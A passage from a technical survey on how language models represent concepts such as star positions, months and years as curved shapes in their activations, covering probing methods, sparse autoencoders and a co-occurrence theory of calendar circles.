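The layout can also come from the prompt. Park and colleagues (2025) found that when a prompt follows a random walk on a grid, the model's activations take on the shape of the grid. As with other random walks, this result needs caution, because neighbouring positions on the grid also occur next to each other in the text. If the model merely gives similar activations to items that occur together, a plot of the leading principal components will look something like the grid.

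### A sphere of stars

The most detailed surface so far is a map of the night sky. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tested seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters on the names of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 others, such as galaxies and nebulae. Each name appeared in 25 prompts about what lies near it, such as "the closest constellation to X is". None of the prompts mentioned coordinates.

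They recorded the last token's activation at every layer and kept the leading principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to the objects' true positions on a sphere. To test the map, they predicted each object's position using a fit to all the others. With the top eight components, the fit has only nine adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the sphere, too few to memorise the positions of 187 objects.

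At their best layers, predictions from all but one of the models explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average, and even an error of 21 degrees narrows the position to about 3 per cent of the sky. The sphere was clearly visible in layer 66 of Mistral Large 2, which has 88 layers.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested two other possible arrangements, a flat star chart and a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth. A flat chart has a seam, so neighbouring stars on either side of it lie at opposite edges. In the top eight components, the coordinate with the seam contributed nothing to the distances between objects. Distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relation to distance from Earth. It depended more on the type of object, with constellations farther out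 than stars.

The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose activations showed the sphere much less clearly. When asked directly for coordinates, it still placed more than 70 per cent of the objects within 1 degree of their true positions. A model can therefore give accurate star positions without a clear sphere in the leading components of its activations. Models with a clear sphere also give the positions far more accurately than the sphere represents them, so the sphere's role is unclear.

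The sphere depends strongly on the wording of the prompt. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts and kept the kind that gave better results. On generic prompts about an object's age, brightness or mythology, the sphere almost vanished from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. It is best described as an arrangement that models produce when the text is about which objects are near each other, rather than as a fixed map attached to star names.

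### Scoring one shape against another

Most of these shapes came from someone looking at a plot. Tiblias and colleagues developed supervised multidimensional scaling to compare candidate shapes by number. The method works as follows:

1. Give each prompt a label. For dates, 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.
2. Express each candidate shape as a formula for the distance between two labels. If δ is the difference between them, the distance is δ on a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) on a semicircle, and 2 sin(πδ) on a circle. For clusters, it is 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others.
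3. Use ordinary multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into ideal positions in three dimensions.
4. Fit a linear map from the activations to the ideal positions.
5. Apply the map to new prompts and compute the stress, which is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared ideal distances. The score is −log(stress), so a higher score means a better fit.

The formulas differ most for dates far apart. The first and last days of the year are 1 unit apart on the line, 2 on the semicircle and 0 on the circle.

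Tiblias and colleagues' prompts described three people and the times at which they did something, then asked which person fitted a description. In one task, for example, each person took a bus on a different date, and the prompt ended with "The first person that took a bus was". These are some of the average scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Task | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
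|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it first? (calendar dates) | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Who did it in a given season? | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | **6.85** |
| Whose activity ends first? (durations) | 1.87 | **2.94** | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Who is oldest? (born on the day of a historical event) | 1.81 | 1.74 | **1.99** | 1.71 | 0.58 |

The best-fitting shape usually matches the meaning of the variable, and it was mostly the same in models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Events of the twentieth century fit a semicircle best, which agrees with the U-shape for years. Durations fit a logarithmic line, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and several months. However, Tiblias and colleagues chose durations that were spaced roughly logarithmically, and they warn that this choice may have produced the result.

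The top-ranked shape often fits only slightly better than the next. For dates, the circle has a stress of 0.10 and the semicircle 0.12. Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times and found that the ranking was stable, but a ranking can be stable even when the differences are small. The right shape may also be missing from the ranking, since the method compares only shapes that a researcher has thought of.

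The season scores need the most careful interpretation because every shape in the table scores above 6, including the line. With only four seasons, as with seven weekdays, a fitted linear map can produce almost any arrangement, even on new prompts. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case in another task, where the only labels are warm and cold months and the shapes tie almost exactly. Their control with randomised labels scored much worse than the real labels, which shows that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't help choose between shapes.

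The best-fitting shape also changes with the question. At the token where the date ends, the activations fit a circle. At the last token of the prompt, they still fit a circle if the question is who came first, but fit clusters if the question is about seasons or temperature. This suggests that the model reorganises the information for the task, but the researchers' labels also change between these tasks, which could explain part of the difference. To show that the circle has gone, a researcher would also need to test its fit on the season prompts using the original dates as labels.

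The circle matches the calendar better than it matches the task. Finding who came first requires an order from January to December, but a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January. A higher score for the date circle also didn't predict success at the task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a higher score, at 2.86, than the Llama model, but only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered the questions better than chance.

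Tiblias and colleagues extended the method to places by asking which of two people lived closer to a third. For the locations of cities, a sphere scored highest of the shapes they tried in all three models. In Llama it scored 2.29, against 2.12 for the next best. This result makes doubtful Berdnikov and Liokumovich's later claim that their sky map is the first curved, irreducible manifold of more than one dimension found in a language model.

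### How common regular shapes are

Calendars, colours and the sky are natural subjects to study because people already know what shape to expect, but they are not typical of the concepts a model represents. Most concepts, such as "contract" or "irony", have no obvious scale, and nobody would recognise the correct shape in a plot. *Capsule Lens* (2026) calls the evidence behind broad hypotheses about neural geometry "suggestive yet partial".

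Searches that don't start from a chosen concept have found few regular shapes. Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and found the circles for days, months and years the most interesting. They also inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups in Mistral 7B, where only those for days and months were clearly irreducible and easy to interpret. Some groups scored highly on irreducibility without forming a recognisable shape. The eleven highest in GPT-2 included one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B", whose points showed only some clustering by the next word. Engels and colleagues don't know whether regular shapes are rare, have too many dimensions to see in a plot, or were missed by their search.

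Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting these structures in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They trained a network to describe activations with units that can each cover several directions. A unit needs two directions to capture a circle and three for a sphere. In layer 18 of a small Qwen 3.5 model, much of the structure needed only one direction. Five were enough for most units, but a long tail needed more.

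These figures describe the network's learned units, not the share of the model's concepts that form curves, and they depend on the network's design. When Dooms and colleagues removed the constraint that each unit use few directions, most units spread over nearly all the available dimensions. Many of the multi-directional units also had no smooth curve. The unit for the USA had separate small clusters for the parts of "U.S.", and a unit for years had overlapping straight lines instead of the arc that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2.

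## Sparse autoencoders and curved representations

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the weekday and month circles in activations from ordinary text. SAEs were designed for concepts represented as single directions. They can still represent a curve, but they split it among several directions, and researchers then have to work out which directions belong together.

### Splitting an activation into directions

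SAEs are a response to superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains that a layer with *n* units may linearly represent many more than *n* features, even though it has only *n* perpendicular directions. This is possible if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so reading one feature picks up little of another. PCA can't separate the features because it returns at most one direction per dimension.

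An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large sample of activations. It works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies an activation **x** by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, **x̂**.
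3. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the coefficients).

The last term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. Some designs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Without either constraint, an SAE with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct each activation in infinitely many ways, and nothing in training would favor directions that match the model's features.

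This design assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Each direction is fixed and only its coefficient varies, so a direction can express how strongly a concept is present but not which of several values the concept takes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues used synthetic data to show that an SAE fails to recover concepts that violate its assumptions.

### A circle made of straight lines

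Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. To rebuild the point at 30°, the SAE needs a coefficient of 0.87 on the first direction and 0.50 on the second, a total of 1.37. If the dictionary has eight directions, 45° apart, the SAE needs coefficients of 0.37 on the direction at 0° and 0.71 on the one at 45°, a total of 1.07. Both dictionaries rebuild the point exactly, but the larger one has a smaller sparsity penalty.

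| Directions | Arc over which each is active | Average sum of coefficients | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 | 0.97 |

The average sum of the coefficients is tan(δ/2)/(δ/2), where δ is the angle between neighbouring directions in radians. It can't fall below 1, so each extra direction reduces the sum by less than the one before. This formula assumes ideal coefficients, which a one-layer encoder can only approximate when the directions are close together. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on a circle. The larger SAEs tiled the circle with shorter arcs, which reduced the loss slightly.

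A tile's coefficient peaks at a preferred angle and falls off on either side, like the tuning curve of a head-direction cell. Together the tiles cover the circle, much as place cells cover a track.

### Grouping directions that point the same way

Engels and colleagues' search relies on this tiling. Engels and colleagues reasoned that the sparsity penalty would lead an SAE to use many similar directions for a circle, so similarity could reveal which ones belong together. They proceeded as follows:

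1. Compute the cosine between every pair of directions in the dictionary, and link the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold.
2. Treat each connected set of directions as a group.
3. Rebuild the model's activations from one group at a time, leaving out those for which no direction in the group is active.
4. Look for a shape in the principal components, or test the group for irreducibility.

Whether the method finds a curve depends on how closely the SAE's directions are spaced along it. With 24 directions evenly spaced around a circle and a cosine threshold of 0.9, each direction links to its neighbours, so the whole circle becomes one group even though opposite directions have a cosine of −1. If there were only four, neighbouring directions would be perpendicular and the method would miss the circle.

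To find the calendar circles, Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. Reconstructing activations from one group of SAE features removes the rest of the sentence's content, so the method doesn't need template prompts. But the resulting plots show the SAE's reconstruction, which depends partly on its dictionary. Engels and colleagues also found calendar circles by applying PCA directly to activations, which provides useful independent support.

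### Capture, shattering and dilution

Grouping would be easier if an SAE used the same few directions at every point on a curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. They call it shattering when the SAE uses almost entirely different directions for different parts of the curve. Dilution is between the two, with many overlapping directions and no small set that can rebuild the whole curve.

They first trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs came closest to capture when they could use about four directions per point. Fewer directions led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

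They then tested five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 times as many dictionary directions as the layer has dimensions. For each known curve, they added the most useful directions one at a time and measured how much of the curve's variance the set explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so these SAEs were in dilution. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some directions that responded to the final digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

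Individual directions also differed between SAEs, but the SAEs' coefficients for points on the same curve were strongly aligned. In the circle example, turning all eight directions by 10° gives a dictionary that works equally well, which may explain how two SAEs can learn different directions but represent the same shape.

An informal replication in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, also found the weekday circle in a group of dictionary features, this time from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's later computations. The circle looked much sharper in these features than in the raw activations, but part of the difference came from a large average component shared by all the raw activations. With the averages subtracted, the features still gave the cleaner pattern, in which only adjacent days had positive similarity.

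Dilution makes cosine similarity a poor guide to which directions belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with measures based on when directions are active, including one from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each direction has a value *s* of +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the model assigns each combination a probability proportional to

exp(sum of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over all pairs + sum of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

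The *h* terms account for how often each direction is active. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two directions after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Directions that cover different parts of a curve exclude each other, so a strong coupling of either sign can mean two directions belong to the same curve.

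Ising couplings clearly separated directions for colours, weekdays and temperatures, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active when another is, worked about as well. The test covered only nine directions, which the researchers had selected using labels. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping a workaround, because many directions respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the couplings.

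### Labels that miss the rhyme

Researchers usually interpret an SAE by having a language model read the texts that activate each direction and write a label for it. If a direction covers only part of a curve, an accurate label can still miss what the whole curve represents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a mild example, in which one end of the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other has a label about extreme heat. A reader could guess from these two labels that the curve represents temperature.

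Goodfire also found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". The company lists 23 SAE directions that rebuild the curve, along with their automatic labels. Seventeen labels describe words or fragments spelled with "or", such as words beginning with "Hor" and the word "correlation". The other six include ones for closing HTML tags, the sides of triangles and human evolution. Someone who read all the labels might notice the shared spelling, but none of the labels mentions rhyme or indicates the order of words along the curve.

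Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument, because it builds interpretability tools and says it is developing new architectures for finding manifolds. Michaud and colleagues and many of Bhalla's co-authors also did their work there. But the list of labels is public, so readers can judge this example themselves.

### Whether curves crowd out rarer features

Tiling could also use up directions that an SAE needs for other features. Even large dictionaries leave out much of what a model represents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE with 13 million features that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although Anthropic's Claude model also contained information about small coffee shops there.

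Michaud and colleagues used a simple model to ask whether curves make this worse. They assumed that the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as 1/*n*^β when the SAE uses *n* directions for it. The SAE does best by adding directions wherever they reduce the total loss most. If β is larger than α, the number of features it finds grows in proportion to the number of directions, *N*. If β is smaller, extra directions keep going to common curves, and the number of features grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million directions found 3 million features.

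Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the curves. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem, on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two directions per dimension. This is probably because a short arc requires the encoder to ignore inputs below a fixed threshold, which gives a wide arc for points far from the centre and a narrow arc, or none, for points close to it. The points on GPT-2's weekday cone also vary in distance from the centre.

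Very fine tiling would also leave many directions almost parallel to their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found little sign of this in SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A few directions had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the SAE they examined, those neighbours did not activate once across more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against tiling as fine as 24 directions around a circle, but not against tiling with eight, where neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs use many of their features to tile curves.

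### Fitting the curve directly

A researcher who already knows the variable can fit its curve without an SAE. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced a method for this called the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe for time predicts the year itself, while the Manifold Probe searches for the smooth functions of the year that a linear map can best predict from the activations. It finds the most predictable function, then the most predictable one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It then uses regression to find the direction in activation space for each function. For a flat circle, the functions would be the sine and cosine of the angle.

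Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He combined the five most predictable functions into new ones that roughly separated the decades. On works not used to fit the probe, the activations explained between 34 and 44 per cent of the variance in each new function. If the years lay along a straight line, a linear readout couldn't single out a decade in the middle, because it could only rise or fall steadily along the line. For places in the United States, the same method gave functions that picked out many individual states. Adding vectors from the fitted time curve to the activations also shifted the release years that the model predicted, so the model appears to use this information.

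The probe assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the activation. But songs from different decades also differ in style, so a curve fitted for time could include some information about genre. The probe also needs a lot of labelled data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

Other researchers are building dictionaries from units that cover several directions instead of one. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues do this, as do the networks in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which learn blocks of directions from image models and limit how many blocks are active. An active block can use all its directions together, so one block of two directions could represent every point on a circle, which removes the incentive to tile it. The learned concepts typically had two to four dimensions, and the blocks described activations more compactly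 than single directions did.

### Whether a circle is still linear

In July 2024, Olah responded to the first version of Engels and colleagues' paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), in an informal collection of notes from Anthropic. He argued that linear features don't have to be one-dimensional. He defined a representation as linear if the model combines features by adding their vectors and makes a feature more intense by scaling its vector. A representation that arranges the weekdays in a circle can meet both conditions. Engels and colleagues agreed and changed "Linear" in their title to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

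Olah's definition still restricts the shapes a feature can have. Each point on the curve lies on a ray from the origin, and moving along that ray changes only the intensity, not the meaning. Different days must therefore lie at different angles. The weekday cone in GPT-2 fits this definition, but a shape in which later days were simply farther from the origin would not.

On this view, an SAE direction is one ray from a continuous family, none of which is special. Steering vectors and linear probes for a single value, such as Tuesday, can still work because that value has its own ray. It is harder to say what makes a circle one feature instead of several directions that occur together. Olah suggested checking for continuity, for example whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

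## How text statistics produce calendar circles

GPT-2 small has a circle of weekdays in its activations, but its answers to weekday questions are about as accurate as guesses, so the circle probably didn't come from practice at calendar arithmetic. It could instead come from the model's training text. Writers mention January near February more often than near August, so a model that gives similar vectors to words that occur together could place the months in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* and tested it on word counts from Wikipedia.

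### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts with word embeddings, a simpler predecessor of language models. An embedding model such as word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence. It learns these vectors only from how often pairs of words appear near each other.

Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together in a short stretch of text, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their separate frequencies. For unrelated words, *P*ᵢⱼ equals *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The theory measures the departure from this with a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

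*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

The entry is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts. It is 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts.

Training adjusts the vectors until the inner product of any two is as close as possible to the matching entry of *M*. When the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they can't match every entry, and the closest fit uses the eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues. Each of a word's coordinates is its entry in one of these eigenvectors times the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. An earlier paper from the same group showed that word2vec approximately learns this solution. If the vectors have enough dimensions to match the whole matrix, the shape of the twelve months depends only on their 12-by-12 block of *M*, so it can be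 calculated from word counts without training a model.

### Four seasons by hand

Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its neighbours and 0.2 to the opposite season. The matrix is then

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

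An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per season, that the matrix only rescales. Take the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0. For spring, the matrix gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8. For summer it gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, for autumn −0.8 and for winter 0. The result is the same pattern multiplied by 0.8, which is its eigenvalue. The matrix has four such patterns:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
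|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the first pattern because it is the same for every season. Scaling each remaining pattern to unit length and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' coordinates. The two patterns with equal eigenvalues put spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last pattern adds a third coordinate, 0.22 for spring and autumn and −0.22 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.

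If neighbours have similarity *a* and opposites have similarity *b*, the eigenvalues after centring are 1 − *b* for the circular pair and 1 − 2*a* + *b* for the alternating pattern. The circle therefore comes first only if neighbours are more similar than opposites (*a* > *b*).

| Neighbours | Opposites | Circular pair | Alternating pattern | Leading shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Circle |
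| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | None stands out |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Spring and autumn on one side, summer and winter on the other |

### Cycles of any length

In the seasons matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. The same happens for any evenly spaced cycle if the similarity of two items depends only on the interval between them, a property that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines and cosines, for the following reason:

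1. Let *C*(*a*) be the similarity of two months that are *a* months apart. Consider the pattern whose value for month *j* is cos(*kj*), where *k* is 30° times a whole number of cycles per year.
2. For month *j*, the matrix adds up *C*(0)cos(*kj*) and, for each interval *a*, the contributions of the months on either side, *C*(*a*)[cos(*k*(*j* − *a*)) + cos(*k*(*j* + *a*))]. At six months there is only one such month, and it contributes half as much.
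3. The bracket equals 2cos(*ka*)cos(*kj*), so every contribution is a multiple of cos(*kj*). The total multiple is the same for every month, and it is the eigenvalue.
4. The sine with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue.

The sine and cosine with one cycle per year therefore have equal variance, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. De and Chaudhuri's calculation for neurons has the same form but uses the overlap between tuning curves instead of co-occurrence.

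Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. The similarity of two months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The months' word vectors formed the predicted loop, and so did the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also attributes the shape of the weekday circle to the statistics of training text.

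When the similarity between months decays exponentially with the time between them, components with more cycles per year have less variance. With a decay length of six months, the pair of components with one cycle holds 61 per cent of the variance across the twelve months, and the pair with two cycles holds 17 per cent. A closed random walk of twelve steps has 63 per cent in its first pair. The theory therefore fits a closed random walk better than a flat circle, a question that plots of weekdays did not settle. The months lie on a closed loop that bends through many dimensions.

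In three dimensions, the two-cycle pair gives the loop a saddle shape, like the rim of a curved potato crisp. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B also rise and fall along a third component, which the original two-dimensional plots did not show.

### Years, ripples and maps

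A sequence such as the years from 1700 to 2020 has two ends, so its matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for similarity that falls exponentially with the gap between years. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer come in equal pairs or complete a whole number of cycles. When similarity falls slowly, they are close to the half wave, full wave and so on of a random walk, and plotting the first two against each other gives the same horseshoe. The faster waves bend the horseshoe into further dimensions. Researchers call these bends ripples, and Gurnee and colleagues had found them in a language model that tracks when to break a line of text.

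Plotting one component of the Wikipedia embeddings for years against another gave curves close to the predicted ones, with kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about those years break the symmetry. Gemma 2 2B also gave similar activations to years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. The model processes each digit as a separate token, so this similarity comes from its input format rather than from history.

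Places have two coordinates and uneven spacing. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that similarity falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres and numerically computed the eigenvectors of the resulting similarity matrix. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B had similar patterns, judged by eye. For Gemma, the researchers left out the first component, which mainly distinguished state names with two tokens, such as West Virginia.

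### Why a linear probe can read the coordinate

A linear probe can approximate a coordinate by adding up a few slow waves. On an open curve, half a wave rises from one end to the other. If similarity falls very slowly, that wave alone accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variance in the year. A ring is harder because the coordinate jumps from December back to January, so one sine accounts for only 61 per cent of the variance, and the first five sines together account for 89 per cent.

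Karkada and colleagues proved that, for *D* coordinates on an evenly spaced periodic grid, the share left unexplained by *r* components shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r*^(1/*D*) once *r* is large. They also trained probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the rest. Adding components at first reduced the error on the test years, but the error rose sharply as the number of components approached 60, where the probe could fit its training years perfectly. Penalising large weights removed this peak.

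This explains how Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could read places and dates from a language model even if training on text had only given neighbouring places and dates similar representations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of their analysis with fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. The vectors predicted 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of places and 42 to 57 per cent of the variance in the years historical figures died.

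Llama-2 did considerably better, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, all the representations ordered items poorly. Part of the gap came from names shared by several people or places. Vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which avoid that ambiguity, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death. A successful probe for a coordinate is therefore weak evidence that a model has built a map or a timeline beyond word associations.

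### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The months can form a circle even without information about how often they appear near one another. Karkada and colleagues removed that information from the Wikipedia statistics by setting *P*ᵢⱼ to *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ for every pair of months, which made the whole block for the months zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They excluded "May" because it is also a common verb, and the other months still formed a circle in the correct order. The inner products of the months' vectors even came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

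Other seasonal words can explain this. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. In the altered statistics, January and February are not directly linked, but both are still linked to "ski", so a "ski" vector close to both also brings them close to each other.

Karkada and colleagues modelled this by giving each seasonal word a preferred time of year, *t*ᵢ, and assuming that its frequency rises and falls around that time. If words occur independently of each other at any given time of year, the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the difference between their preferred times. The co-occurrence matrix for all *N* seasonal words is then circulant, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to *N*. The altered block always has 144 entries, so its effect on the leading eigenvectors shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

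With only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors keep the strongest patterns across the vocabulary, including the seasonal one. Vectors with enough dimensions could reproduce the zeros in the altered block.

In a smaller test with the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without any links between months, the months returned to calendar order. The number words "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore that order. The researchers chose the seasonal words by their association with the months' original vectors, so this test shows only that a few well-chosen words are sufficient. Adding more words reduced the error even when they were chosen at random, but more slowly than adding seasonal words did.

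### Sharing directions between correlated words

The proofs concern word embeddings, which are linear models. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied a network that also sets negative outputs to zero. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in each one. The network had to compress this list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Each word has a direction **w**ᵢ, and the reconstruction for word *i* before the cut-off at zero is

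‖**w**ᵢ‖²*f*ᵢ + sum over other words of (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)*f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

where *f* is 1 if a word is present and 0 if not, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The middle term is interference from other words. Standard accounts of superposition treat interference as noise that a network has to keep small or filter out. Prieto and colleagues show that it can help when words are correlated. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network can give the two words similar directions and let one contribute to the reconstruction of the other. If the text mentions all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

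When the network compressed the data to 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, as did the months' columns in the original data. The arrangement depended on how much the network had to compress. In an artificial version with twelve words whose correlations followed a cycle, the network formed a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the words in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made all the directions perpendicular. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours shared directions because they need smaller weights overall.

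Extra dimensions affect the two models differently because their training targets differ. A word embedding has to reproduce the similarities between words, so the circle remains in any number of dimensions large enough to hold it. Prieto and colleagues' network has to reproduce each word separately and uses similarity only to save space. A large language model has thousands of dimensions but far more features to represent, so it could behave like either model.

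A recognisable arrangement also doesn't guarantee that the network represents each item well. Words that the compressing network reconstructed poorly still formed sensible clusters, because it kept enough information to place them near related words but not enough to recover each one.

Prieto and colleagues contrast these shapes with ones that a task requires. They trained another network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated. A linear probe on the network's city vectors predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, explaining 98 per cent of the variance. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 22 per cent when the researchers removed the two coordinate directions, but was 93 per cent when they kept only those directions. This map developed because the task needed coordinates, and the network used them.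 To tell the two kinds of shape apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches co-occurrence in the data. The check gives evidence about a shape's origin, but a network could still use a shape it inherited from text.

### What distance along a curve means

Co-occurrence determines more than the order of items on a curve. Modell and colleagues asked when the length of a curve in activation space matches distance in the concept, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value of the concept has its own unit vector and that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors is a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the values. The argument then takes three steps:

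1. When *d* is small, the cosine similarity is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is negative.
2. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is −2*g*′(0)*d*². The distance itself is √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*.
3. A path along the curve is a chain of such small steps, so its length is √(−2*g*′(0)) times the length of the matching path in the concept.

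Distances along the curve are then proportional to distances in the concept, even if the curve bends through many dimensions. Straight-line distances may not be proportional, because the assumption applies only to nearby values.

The exponential similarity in Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't quite satisfy this assumption because it has a sharp peak at zero. In a continuous sequence, the curve would therefore be as jagged as a random walk and infinitely long. Keeping only the slow waves on a ring smooths the peak. This may help explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project activations onto a few leading components before distances along the curve were meaningful.

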